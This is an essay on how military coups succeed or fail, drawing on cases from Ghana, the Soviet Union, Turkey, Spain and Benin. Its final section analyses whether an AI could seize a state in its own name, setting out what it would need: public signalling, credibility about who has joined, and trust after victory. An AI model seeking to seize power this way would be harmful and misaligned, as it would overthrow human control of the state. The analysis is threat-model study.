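Majors and colonels command troops directly, so they can put armed men on the streets. But they have no authority to summon the army's other commanders, and a colonel who discusses the president with his equals risks being reported by any of them. They therefore need broadcasts to reach the other units. In Ghana in 1967, plotters against the ruling National Liberation Council gained control of the messaging and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged high-ranking officers from opposing them. Mid-level officers loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. Singh thinks the attempt came close because of its messaging, whereas The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, thinks it shows that loyalty mattered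 more than messaging. Both may be right, because a broadcast can hold back a distant general who is unsure what is happening but has less effect on an officer who can see the plotters for himself.

Low-ranking soldiers cannot call a meeting or order out a battalion. Their best hope is that nobody knows who is in charge for a few hours, so officers who could easily crush them hold back. Singh's account of these coups often describes people caught unprepared. Good Authority mentions a Ghanaian major, Abubakar Sulemana, who escaped being shot by jumping out of his window in a T-shirt and shorts.

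Singh finds that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. Sutton objects that higher rank might mean more force. The Ghanaian cases cannot settle this, especially as two of the three attempts led from the lower ranks succeeded. But three of the cases in Singh's book show in detail how officers came to know what the others knew.

### Ghana, 1978

General Ignatius Acheampong ruled Ghana through a Supreme Military Council, on which he sat with the chief of defence staff and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and border guards. In Singh's account, nearly all the senior officers wanted him gone by 1978. Each could guess that the others felt the same, but an officer who sounded out the wrong colleague would have incriminated himself. The commanders also could not all meet without Acheampong, because that would have looked too suspicious.

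Acheampong solved this problem for them by accident. He sent one of the generals a letter criticising the military's command structure, and the general used it as a pretext to call the others together. Commanders would normally discuss such a complaint, so attending didn't commit anyone to a coup, and they could cite the letter if Acheampong asked about the meeting. Over a series of meetings, what each general had known privately became common knowledge among them, while the president remained unaware. On 5 July they removed him in his office, without bloodshed, and his deputy, Lieutenant General Fred Akuffo, took over.

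The timing supports Singh's theory. The generals already had the troops and the motive when the letter arrived, and it added only a safe reason to talk. The case is weaker evidence that officers will join a side they dislike, because hardly any of these generals disliked the idea of removing Acheampong, and a vote among them would have had the same result.

### Ghana, 1981

Jerry Rawlings was a junior officer in Ghana's air force with no seat on any council. In May 1979, he and six other soldiers tried to overthrow Akuffo and were all arrested, according to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections. Haynes (2023) recounts in *Revolutionary populism and democracy in Ghana* that disgruntled soldiers released him from prison on 4 June and the government fell. Rawlings handed power to an elected government that September. He took it back on 31 December 1981 with, by Singh's account,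 fewer than a dozen armed soldiers.

Much of what helped Rawlings was public long before he seized power. When Hilla Limann became president in 1979, Rawlings made it clear that Limann would live to regret it if he did not do the right thing, according to Graphic Online's *The fall of the 3rd Republic*. The government put Rawlings out of the air force and ran a propaganda campaign against him. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the campaign as so badly handled that it made him look like a martyr. The CIA's *Ghana* (1982) says the authorities uncovered several plots allegedly involving him but were afraid to arrest him because he was popular. The government also broadcast warnings about the threat he posed and pleaded with people not to cooperate with him.

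An ordinary soldier could infer from those warnings that the government thought Rawlings could overthrow it and, since he was still free, that it did not dare to stop him. The soldier also knew that everyone else in the barracks had heard the same warnings. When the shooting began in the early hours of 31 December, few soldiers can have known how many men were involved. But the warnings had helped to make Rawlings the focal actor, so many soldiers probably guessed that he was behind it and expected their comrades to guess the same.

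The government also had private information, but it helped much less. Ghana's truth commission, in findings reproduced in McMaster University's *2MEL References to Commemorate Memorial Monument and Museum Ghana Report* (2022), named Sergeant Kwaku Addai as one of the first soldiers Rawlings contacted. Addai reported the plot, which was originally set for 24 December. Despite his warning, the loyal forces needed intelligence on the night itself, and mutineers killed another sergeant, Seidu Azar, while he was trying to gather it.

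Four weeks later, the CIA's analysts reported that a small group of enlisted men had rallied to Rawlings shortly after the coup began, but that most military personnel were apathetic. The lower ranks showed none of the jubilation of 1979, and many officers blamed Rawlings for that year's split between officers and men. He would probably have struggled to win an election, but he only needed most soldiers to stay out of the way while they worked out who was winning. Soldiers who resisted risked facing the new government alone, and each unit that stood aside made that risk look greater to the next.

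Accounts of Rawlings's popularity differ. Haynes writes that the coup initially appeared to have broad support in Ghana, while the CIA found little enthusiasm among most Ghanaians. The CIA wrote its report within a month and not for publication, which makes it more credible. However, the new government's main contacts with Western diplomats were two moderate senior officers, who may have coloured what the analysts heard. Brittain, in *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, traces both of Rawlings's seizures of power to despair at the state of the country. She quotes his first broadcast, in which he said that this was not a coup and that he wanted "nothing less than a revolution". Singh's theory gives little weight to such appeals for support, and Rawlings's name may have helped him more than the speech did.

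A less famous man also claimed victory by radio in June 1983, but failed. He announced on Accra radio that "revolutionary fighters" had disbanded Rawlings's ruling council, and he called for the arrest of ten officers, including the army's commander. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ghanaian council survives apparent coup attempt*, he was an "operational commander" named Carlos Halidu Gyiwah. Government forces retook the station and regained control. Soldiers had little reason to expect one another to follow Gyiwah, and by calling for the army commander's arrest, he also revealed that the commander was still free and opposed him.

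### The Soviet Union, 1991

The Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had the high rank that Rawlings lacked. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the security service. Their coup should have been one of the easiest if rank and firepower decided the outcome, but it failed.

On the morning of 19 August, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea, was too ill to govern and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Tanks drove into Moscow. For a few hours, the committee nearly had what plotters want, because the whole country had heard a single account and knew everyone else had heard it.

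But the committee had failed to detain Boris Yeltsin, president of the Soviet Union's Russian republic. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside it and denounced the coup. At the committee's televised press conference that evening, viewers could see the hands of Gennady Yanayev, the acting president, trembling. The state television news then showed Yeltsin on the tank. By nightfall, an officer anywhere in the country could know that Yeltsin had been openly resisting all day without being stopped, and that his fellow officers had seen the same pictures.

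This especially damaged the committee's story that a sick president had stepped aside, which implied that there was no contest. Once Yeltsin was on the tank, there plainly was a contest, and the committee had given officers little reason to think it was winning.

Yeltsin's side then tried to change what officers believed about one another. According to Orbach, it spread claims that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. This misinformation had its most important effect on the plotters themselves. They had surrounded Yeltsin with far superior forces, but they quarrelled, distrusted one another and delayed the assault on the parliament. When they had to decide, they were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

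The plotters probably should have captured Yeltsin on the first morning. He commanded very few troops, so capturing him would have mattered mainly because officers would then have seen no prominent person in Moscow resisting.

### When no single station reaches everyone

The Ghanaian and Soviet plotters could each address their whole country from one or two places. In the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook, Luttwak wrote that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and broadcasting matters less as people turn to social media, which he calls "narrowcasting". That July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

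The plotters' timing went wrong first. *July 15 Revisited*, published by SETA, a Turkish think tank close to the government, reports that fear of exposure led them to bring the start forward from 3 a.m. to 8 p.m., which disrupted their plans. The attempt became visible at about 10 p.m. (Esen and Gumuscu 2017), and by around 11 p.m. television networks were telling the public that a small group of renegades had launched a coup (Al-Monitor 2016). The first account to reach both Turkish officers and the public was therefore almost the opposite of a claim of victory.

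Shortly after midnight, soldiers who had seized the state broadcaster, TRT, had a newscaster read their declaration. Singh told On the Media that the broadcast lacked credibility. The statement was anonymous, and viewers saw a presenter where they might have expected a general, so officers inclined to join the coup could not tell who was behind it.

The plotters had also left CNN Türk on the air. Within about 15 minutes, Erdoğan appeared on it by video call to a presenter's phone and asked people to go out into the streets. Soldiers shut the channel down only afterwards. The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* reports that other media groups kept broadcasting against the coup, with TRT the exception. Middle East Eye describes live video from people's phones showing civilians standing on tanks and armed soldiers surrendering to crowds. An undecided officer could see that the president was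 free and that the rebels had no visible leader, and he could assume that his colleagues were watching much the same thing.

People organised resistance that night through Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, according to a CNN Türk journalist writing in Informed Comment (2017), who thought the plotters had wrongly assumed that their declaration on TRT was a sufficient show of power. But Singh told On the Media that Twitter spreads information privately. Someone who reads a message on a phone may not know how many others have read it, whereas a president's appearance on national television is a public signal. The phone let Erdoğan speak from beyond the plotters' reach, and television let each viewer know that others were watching. Widely shared posts fall somewhere between private messages and television, because a count of millions of views gives each viewer some evidence about the others. Singh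 thought it was too early to say how far social media would change coups.

Commentators disagree about whether Turkey counts against Singh. Orbach argues that the rebels did what Singh would have recommended, seizing a major station and presenting the coup as finished, and that it did not help them. He concludes that the emphasis on broadcasting is a little dated. Singh answers that they did it badly, which is suspiciously convenient, since anyone can find fault with a broadcast after a coup has failed. But Singh had stressed the content of the message in his book two years before the coup attempt, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, also faulted the plotters for planning a military operation without an effective political and communications plan.

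Luck may have mattered as much. DW's *Coup failure* suggests that the night might have gone very differently if the helicopter team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Erdoğan prevailed partly because the plotters were incompetent, since they failed to arrest the president and prime minister or to control the media. Erdoğan's escape helped him both through what he then said and because people could see he was free, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

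New technology did not put the two sides on an equal footing either. Esen and Gumuscu argue in *Turkey* (2017) that the ruling party's control over both conventional and social media helped it mobilise supporters during the crisis. Orbach expects that, as in Moscow in 1991, neither side in a modern coup will be able to silence the other. Plotters will therefore need allies in the media before they begin, and each side will try to make the other's news look fake.

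Whether the government appears to be in control affects which side benefits when undecided units wait. Limann's government in 1981 gave officers little sign that it was still in control, so every unit that stayed in barracks seemed to have accepted Rawlings. In Turkey, the president was on television, so a unit that did nothing looked loyal.

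## How well the evidence supports the coordination account

The Turkish plotters of 2016 broadcast badly, failed to catch the president and had little public support, so all three accounts of coups can explain their failure. To choose between the accounts, we need cases where they predict different outcomes, such as coups where a weak or unpopular force wins, or where nobody acts on a confident claim of victory.

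### The case for a battle

Luttwak argues that plotters need only be stronger for a few hours in a few places in the capital, before the rest of the army can react. Speed matters because surprise is their main advantage and it soon runs out. They need only keep units outside the plot from intervening, whatever those units' officers think of the cause. This version of the battle account can explain why most coups are bloodless, since a garrison that is cut off or outgunned may surrender without a shot.

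If coups are battles, the side with more usable force at the critical moment should win, and a false claim of victory should matter only if it slows the enemy down. Under the coordination account, the stronger side can lose because its members doubt one another, as the Soviet committee did in 1991, and fewer than a dozen armed men can win, as in Ghana in 1981. Both cases are hard to explain if coups are battles.

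The failed coup in Saigon in November 1960 is harder for Singh to explain. The officers who attacked President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace held the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport. But the presidential guard had warning and kept them out of the palace, and two infantry divisions from outside the city answered an appeal from Diem's aides and surrounded the rebels. Controlling the airwaves did not make up for failing to take the palace.

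The wider record shows a similar pattern. Coups between 1950 and 2017 were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. But plotters who are already winning can capture the leader more easily, so some of the correlation may come from success leading to capture.

Capturing a leader also changes what officers expect. When army plotters arrested Reid Cabral, the head of the Dominican government, in April 1965, most of the armed forces stayed passive. The National Police, the government's intended counterweight to the army, joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. Nobody had defeated them, but they probably saw little point in defending a government whose leader was already under arrest. In Mali in 2020, soldiers sent a very clear public signal by making President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta read out his resignation on television.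 Diem's guard sent the opposite signal in 1960, because as long as the palace held out, the two divisions had reason to think that the president could still win.

### The case for an election

If a coup works like an election within the military, with officers backing the side they prefer, plotters should succeed most often against rulers who have lost the army's respect. Officers who dislike the plotters should also resist even when they expect the coup to succeed.

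The 2017 coup in Zimbabwe fits this account well. The generals who forced Robert Mugabe to resign called their action Operation Restore Legacy. Tendi argues in *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe's 2017 Military Coup* that it was in effect a vote of no confidence in Mugabe, and that it succeeded because soldiers who had fought in the independence war of the 1970s believed in its stated ideal. But the coup's leaders were senior generals, so Singh would also have expected them to win.

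Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese armies, argues that Singh underrates ideology. In Berlin on 20 July 1944, the conspirators at first swayed many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup. But they failed to take the radio stations, and in the late afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on air that Hitler was alive. Even some of their supporters then began to desert them. The episode resembles a coordination game, but the announcement mattered so much largely because officers on both sides had assumed all along that ordinary soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow a coup while he lived.

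In Tokyo in February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers in an uprising, killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. The army's senior officers were divided, and for a few hours some of the undecided seemed to lean towards the rebels. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the generals to put the uprising down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not. Almost everyone, including the rebels, regarded his authority as divine. The generals took three days to end the uprising only because they wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

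Orbach concludes that ideology and civilian elites can decide a coup. Both cases still fit a slightly amended coordination account, in which officers use what they know of their colleagues' convictions to guess how they will act. An officer with no reverence for the emperor would still have been foolish to defy him in an army full of men who revered him. Orbach's account and the amended one predict different results only when officers misjudge one another, or when most of them expect the side they dislike to win.

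Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt to overthrow the Venezuelan government had widespread support but failed, which Singh attributes to a garbled message. Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge, accepts this example but suspects that plotters can often broadcast a convincing message only because soldiers already regard the government as illegitimate. She points to the coup attempts against Jerry Rawlings in his early years in power, which Singh does not examine and which may have failed because Rawlings was popular.

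### What the counts measure

Statistics on hundreds of coups may not be a better test than disputed cases, because researchers count different things. Unlike Powell and Thyne, Singh excludes attempts by civilians alone and counts a coup as successful only if the new government is substantively different. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms list, which leaves out coups led by civilians and requires the plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven. The paper also tabulates the totals of older lists, including those by Marshall and Marshall and by Erica De Bruin. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has the largest list.

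| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–October 2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The figures for Powell and Thyne's updated list come from *coups and regimes*, which used the October 2024 version. The Cline Center's 880 attempts consist of 472 realised coups and 408 failed ones. The Center also records 281 conspiracies, and counting these as failures would lower the success rate to 41 per cent.

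Failed coups are much harder to count than successful ones, because a plot that collapsed overnight may go unnoticed. To build their original list, Powell and Thyne looked for independent evidence of 1,259 alleged coups that earlier researchers had recorded, and set aside about 810 of them. Of these, they could not confirm that 171 had happened, another 167 involved no open challenge to the executive, and 153 were attacks by insurgents. The true success rate could therefore be lower than any of these lists suggests.

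Albrecht and colleagues find a wide gap similar to the one Singh found between high and low ranks. In their data, coups by elite officers succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time and coups by combat officers 29 per cent.

The distinction between elite and combat officers is based on closeness to power, not rank. Elite officers include service chiefs, defence ministers from the military and members of ruling juntas. Combat officers are everyone else, including other generals. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he overthrew Egypt's monarchy in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, but only the 1954 coup counts as an elite one, because by then he sat on the junta. In De Bruin's data, 49 of the combat officers' coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 of the elite ones had none. The wide gap between the two groups therefore suggests that a place in the ruling circle may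 matter at least as much as a general's rank.

Albrecht and colleagues, like Singh, attribute the gap to elite officers' greater ability to coordinate, but Sutton's objection that such officers may have more force applies here too. The gap could also arise because insiders and outsiders start coups at different odds of success.

### Why about half of all coups succeed

Plotters can choose when to strike, and the battalion commander's calculation applies to them too. If they would gain *G* by winning and lose *L* by failing, both compared with doing nothing, launching a coup is worthwhile when its chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, plotters will wait until their chance of success is above one half.

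The odds might reach that point every five years against a shaky government and every fifty years against a solid one. If plotters always move at the first opportunity, the shaky government faces ten times as many coups, but half of the coups succeed in both countries. The success rate then measures how much risk plotters will accept and doesn't measure how stable the governments are.

Francesco Capozza's *When Coups Win* starts from the observation that about half of coup attempts succeed, and that this rate has hardly changed while attempts have become much rarer. In Capozza's model, a core of plotters moves "at the first moment its prospects justify the risk of hanging", which would explain the steady success rate. Baker and colleagues also note this pattern, and observe that a fall in attempts by itself could reflect stronger regimes, smaller rewards for plotters, different information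 or new ways of coordinating.

By the same arithmetic, some of the gap between insiders and outsiders that Singh attributes to generals' skill at creating expectations may only reflect generals' greater caution. If outsiders strike when their chance of success is 29 per cent, they must value victory at about 2.4 times what they would lose by failing. Insiders who wait for 76 per cent behave as if they would lose over three times as much by failing as they would gain by winning. That is plausible, since a service chief has a high position to lose and little room to rise, and a captain is in the opposite situation.

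Plotters do not judge their chances perfectly, however. Powell and Thyne's list shows 13 coup attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed. If each had had an even chance of success, the probability of 13 failures would be about 1 in 8,000. Haiti also had 13 attempts, and nine succeeded. Venezuelan plotters either accepted terrible odds or repeatedly misjudged them, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

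Selection also complicates any test of whether broadcasts help coups succeed. Plotters who can reach a television studio have usually already got past some guards, so coups with broadcasts might succeed more often even if nobody listened. Australian Outlook reports that Singh's statistical models allow for lasting differences between countries and for the rarity of coups, but these corrections cannot show how likely success seemed to the plotters when they launched the coup.

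### Purges and fence-sitters

Capozza and Singh both treat a coup as a coordination problem among the elite and give crowds little importance. In Capozza's model, what a participant adds to a coup depends on arms, command and proximity, so a person with none of these adds nothing. Singh thinks civilians matter mainly when they can influence officers. The crowds in Istanbul in 2016 fit neither account well, because they physically obstructed soldiers as well as showing that the president still had support.

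Proximity could also explain Capozza's claim that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. A general at headquarters may have fewer soldiers within reach than a colonel with a regiment, but he can give orders and works close to the president. If Capozza means officers like this general, the claim agrees with Albrecht and colleagues' figures and counts against a crude version of the battle account.

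Capozza's model differs from Singh's account mainly in what undecided officers do. In Singh's account, they want to avoid bloodshed, and many of them wait. In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, and an officer who waits may be purged too. Undecided officers therefore hurry to join a side instead of leaving the risks to others, and a reputation for cruelty helps the side that has it.

The neutral commander from the earlier example shows why this works only up to a point. He needed a 60 per cent chance of success before joining, partly because staying out of a winning coup would cost him 2. If the plotters are known to be vindictive and staying out would cost him 8, he needs only about 38 per cent. But if they are so vindictive that they are also likely to purge the officers who helped them, joining a winning coup might cost him 7. That is only 1 better than staying out, so he needs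 an 86 per cent chance. In Capozza's words, a junta "feared enough is a junta not worth joining". Purging also harms the side that does it, and at the extreme, coups stop because the state is no longer worth seizing.

Capozza also concludes that indiscriminate terror brings regimes down, while selective terror protects them. One reason may be that officers who could be purged whatever they do have little to lose by joining a coup.

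The cases so far fit Singh's account, in which officers wait to choose a side, better than Capozza's, in which they hurry to choose one. Most of Ghana's soldiers stood aside in 1981, as did most of the Dominican forces in 1965. Capozza could reply that few of these men were important enough to purge. To settle this, we would need to know when each important commander chose a side and whom he feared at the time.

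### Coordination in the laboratory

Unlike historians of coups, experimenters can control what each player knows. In a review, Baker and colleagues report that Heinemann (2024) found only limited evidence that people settle on the outcome global games predict. Helland and others (2021) found that a less demanding theory, called level-*k* reasoning, often explains behaviour better.

Level-*k* reasoning assumes that people begin with a crude guess about others and think only a few steps beyond it. In the full theory, the neutral commanders whose estimates of the government's strength are off by at most 0.05 bring down governments with a strength of up to 0.40. Suppose instead that each commander simply guesses that half of the others will join. He then expects the coup to topple any government with a strength of up to 0.5, so he joins if his estimate is 0.49 or less, and governments of up to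 about 0.49 fall. If everyone thinks one step further and expects the others to use that rule, the limit drops only to 0.48. Reaching 0.40 would take very many steps.

The starting guess now matters a great deal. If a confident broadcast leads each commander to guess that 80 per cent of the others will join, and he again reasons no further, governments with a strength of up to 0.76 fall. If a clumsy broadcast leads him to guess 20 per cent, only governments with a strength of up to 0.22 fall. In the full theory, the limit is 0.40 whatever anyone guessed at first, because the chains of reasoning from both ends lead there.

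The experiments weaken the global games models but do little harm to Singh's theory, which requires only that first impressions matter. They are poor evidence about soldiers, though, because volunteers who guess wrong lose only a little money, and none of them have spent years serving alongside the other players.

### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on Benin's state television, announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon, and named Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri as their leader. Within hours, the interior minister said loyal troops had foiled the coup. Nigeria sent fighter jets and ground troops at the government's request, and that evening Talon appeared on television to say the situation was under control.

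These plotters avoided one of the Turkish mistakes. Uniformed men made the announcement themselves, put a name to the coup and said the president had already been removed. If a firm claim of victory were enough, they should have succeeded.

Singh's theory can explain the coup's failure in two ways. First, the plotters never showed Talon in custody, so they could not back up their most important claim, and the government contradicted them before other units had chosen a side. Second, the coup came from a lieutenant colonel outside the ruling circle, and coups by such officers usually fail. The battle account explains the failure just as well. The plotters did not seize the president, and Nigeria's air force then joined his side. Its jets changed the balance of force whatever Beninese officers expected of one another, although they also gave anyone wavering a strong reason to expect the plotters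 to lose.

### Explaining coups after they happen

Both accounts can easily explain Benin, which shows the most serious weakness in the evidence for Singh. When a coup with a broadcast fails, someone can always find a flaw in the broadcast. The Turkish announcement was anonymous, Chávez's was garbled, and Benin's lacked a captive president. Singh explained the failure of the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó's call for an uprising the same week, saying in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that information and expectations matter most because they are self-fulfilling. He may well be right, but nobody can observe expectations directly. If the only sign that officers expected a side to win is that it won, no outcome could count against the theory.

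Singh's evidence from Ghana partly answers this objection, because interviewees described what they had believed while the outcome was still uncertain. But seven of the eight coups he studies closely happened in Ghana within fifteen years, and officers there had seen many coups and may have learned to wait for a winner. Anderson makes a similar point about Latin America, where people came to share an understanding of when a coup was legitimate. Anderson argues that countries used to bloodless coups need a different analysis from those where a coup breaks with everything people expect, and gives Chile in 1973 as an example of such a break.

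Orbach also objects to the starting date of 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, warlord China and imperial Japan, and gives African and Latin American armies most of the weight. His own German and Japanese cases partly make up for this. In both, officers drifted towards the side that seemed to be winning, much as Singh would expect, but strong beliefs about a single revered man limited which side could seem to be winning.

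Baker and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because they assume that participants are playing a coordination game and then estimate its components.

Knowing whether plotters belong to the ruling circle helps predict whether a coup will succeed. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, predicting success for every insider attempt and failure for every outsider attempt would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always predicting failure. But all three accounts can explain why insiders win, so this result does not favour any of them.

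A fairer test would record, in the first hours of each new coup, who had spoken in public, what other units could have heard, whether the president was free and which troops were near the capital. It would then use each account to predict the winner. Luttwak doubted that any theory could do this well. He wrote that coups depend on the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals" and called them "quite unpredictable".

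## What officers need from a leader, and what an AI lacks

Luttwak's "strategically well placed individuals" were all human. An AI that tried to seize a state in its own name, with no general speaking for it, would have to win over officers who had never served with it. A sceptic can use the coordination account to argue that it would fail. The argument below is reconstructed from that account, not quoted from any author.

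1. To seize a state, an actor needs most of the state's armed people to join in or stand aside.
2. They do so only when they commonly expect one side to win and can live with its victory.
3. That expectation gathers only around an actor with certain properties.
4. An AI lacks those properties.
5. An AI can neither borrow them from somebody who has them nor do without them.

If all five premises are true, an AI cannot take over a state. The first assumes that humans do the fighting and policing, which may not remain true, and the fifth depends on what a human front man or a forgery could achieve. Past coups are most useful for testing the third and fourth.

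Four properties recur in the cases: officers all notice the actor at the same time, believe its account of who has already joined, trust it to reward and spare them afterwards, and recognise it as entitled to lead or as one of their own. Few leaders have had all four in full. Rawlings had a low rank, but his fame made up for it. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that a leader needs all four, and more plausible if it means that a leader needs enough of them to outdo the rival.

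Nobody has yet observed an army deciding whether to follow an AI, so the evidence comes from laboratory studies, surveys and one government that gave an AI a title.

### Being noticed by everyone at once

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the Spanish parliament and held the deputies at gunpoint. A radio station was covering the session live, and much of the country heard the shots. Nobody in Spain was more conspicuous that evening, yet few units joined him. Listeners had heard an assault in progress, so they knew the outcome was still undecided.

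Romania in December 1989 shows how much power a group can gain from attention when it has no competitor. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled since 1965, fled the capital on 22 December after the army stopped defending him. That afternoon and evening, a handful of people appeared on state television and announced that the National Salvation Front was taking charge. Most viewers had never heard of most of them, but within days they were the government.

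However, the Front's leader, Ion Iliescu, had been a senior Communist Party official until Ceaușescu sidelined him, so generals and officials knew who he was even if the public did not. The army had also already abandoned Ceaușescu, which spared the Front the hardest part of a coup. Romania is good evidence that a group with modest standing can become the focal actor once the previous one has vanished, but it gives little reason to think that complete strangers could do so against a president who is still broadcasting.

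Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but mostly alone, so a chatbot's wide reach doesn't make its messages public. Suppose every officer in an army asked the same assistant on the same night who was winning, and it gave them all the same answer. None would know that the others had asked. The assistant could add that it had told everyone else, but that would be another private message. To send a public signal, it would need a channel that officers knew their colleagues were watching, and somebody would normally have to give it access.

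An AI would also have trouble being a single thing that officers could coordinate around. When Schelling and his friends worked out where to meet, they wanted a landmark that each city had exactly one of. A general is also unique, but an AI system can run as thousands of copies, in several versions, beside rival products that sound much like it. Soldiers who heard contradictory orders from the same system could not settle the matter by asking which was genuine, because both might be. Cryptographic signatures could mark one set of messages as official, but the officers would then be following whoever controlled the signing key.

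### Being believed about who has already joined

The Spanish plotters' best asset was their claim to other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. General José Juste, who commanded an armoured division outside Madrid, had heard that General Alfonso Armada, a former senior member of the royal household, would be at the palace with the king. Juste could check this part of the story, and he telephoned the palace. An aide told him that Armada was not there and was not expected, and Juste held his division back.

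The king then spent hours telephoning the regional commanders one at a time. Each general learned where the king stood but could not be sure what the others had heard. The broadcast, at about a quarter past one in the morning, removed that doubt. General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who had put tanks on the streets of Valencia, withdrew them before daybreak, and Tejero surrendered around midday. Singh credits the broadcast. The calls must have mattered too, since most commanders had already stayed in barracks for more than six hours when it aired, though some were probably waiting to see what happened.

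Singh's point about generals who show their faces explains why such a claim is credible, because a general who lies about having won may be executed. Suppose the neutral commander puts the chance that the plotters have won at 40 per cent, and a general then appears on television to say that they have. The general would certainly say so if it were true. If it were false, fear of a firing squad would leave a 20 per cent chance that he would say it anyway. The commander's estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent he needs to join.

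Now suppose an AI makes the same announcement. If the commander thinks it would do so whether or not it was true, his estimate stays at 40 per cent and he stays in barracks. He will join only if he puts the chance that the AI would make the announcement falsely, were it untrue, below about 44 per cent. It is hard to say what the AI would lose by bluffing. Its operators could shut it down, but he cannot tell whether it would mind, and a copy might survive elsewhere.

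Skill in argument does not solve the coordination problem. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. An AI might well persuade one colonel, but he still has to expect that other colonels have been persuaded too. Because the AI persuaded him in private, he has good reason to wonder what it told them.

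Officers might instead follow an AI they distrusted because they expected their colleagues to trust it. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. If a commander assumes each colleague has a 46 per cent chance of trusting the AI, the coup in the earlier example of the false broadcast has about a 40 per cent chance of success, so he stays out. He would join if he put that chance of trust at about 54 per cent. The survey asked civilians about AI in general, so the exact number is only a rough guide to officers' trust in an AI leader. But a modest rise in how much officers expect one another to trust it could be enough for him to join.

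### Being trusted after the victory

An officer who joins a coup takes the risk now and collects the reward later, from a leader who may no longer need him. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models this problem. A ruler receives income from a territory, and challengers arrive at random. To defeat each one, he needs captains who will fight, and he pays them in the peaceful periods between challenges. Once he has won, he could keep the money instead of paying them.

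One of Myerson's numerical examples shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose the territory yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and both ruler and captains discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Each battle costs a captain the equivalent of 5. If the ruler and his rival have 30 captains each, the odds are even, and a captain will fight only if he expects at least 2.5 a year. The ruler therefore pays his captains 75 a year and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk that he loses a future battle, that income is worth 100 to him.

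If he pays nobody and spends everything until the next challenger throws him out, he gets 360. His captains can work this out too, so they don't believe his promise, and he cannot recruit even one of them against a rival with 30.

Myerson's solution is a court, a council where the captains meet, hear how the ruler has treated each of them, and can remove him if he cheats any one. Cheating then brings him nothing, so he is better off keeping his word for 100. The ruler gains by making himself removable, because otherwise nobody would have fought for him. An absolute leader, at the other extreme, deals with each supporter separately, as if his agents could talk to him but not to one another. With the same numbers, he cannot credibly recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 12 captains, while a leader with a strong court can hold out against 38.

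People usually deal with an AI in this bilateral way, each talking to it separately and knowing little of what it has told or done for others. An AI that recruited officers through private conversations would be an absolute leader in Myerson's sense, and each officer would have to wonder whether it had promised the same ministry to someone else.

It would help if an AI held its conversations in front of all the officers together, but they would also need to be able to remove it afterwards. Human rulers eat, sleep and travel among armed men, so their guards can threaten as well as protect them. An AI would be similarly exposed if its officers kept control of its hardware. If it had copies in other countries, the officers could not remove it that way and would have less reason to trust its promises.

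Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, identifies a related difficulty: AI systems and people will each keep a bargain only as long as the balance of power that produced it lasts, and AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps. An officer who made a deal with an AI this year would know that next year's version might need him much less, especially if the AI expected to command machines that could replace his troops. Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humanity as organised parties, and a single officer would be in a weaker bargaining position than humanity as a whole.

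Myerson also notes that a court protects only people its members see as their own. A ruler can cheat outsiders without losing his courtiers' trust. If an AI's indispensable supporters were other AI systems, human officers could well be the outsiders, and their service would give them no leverage over the regime.

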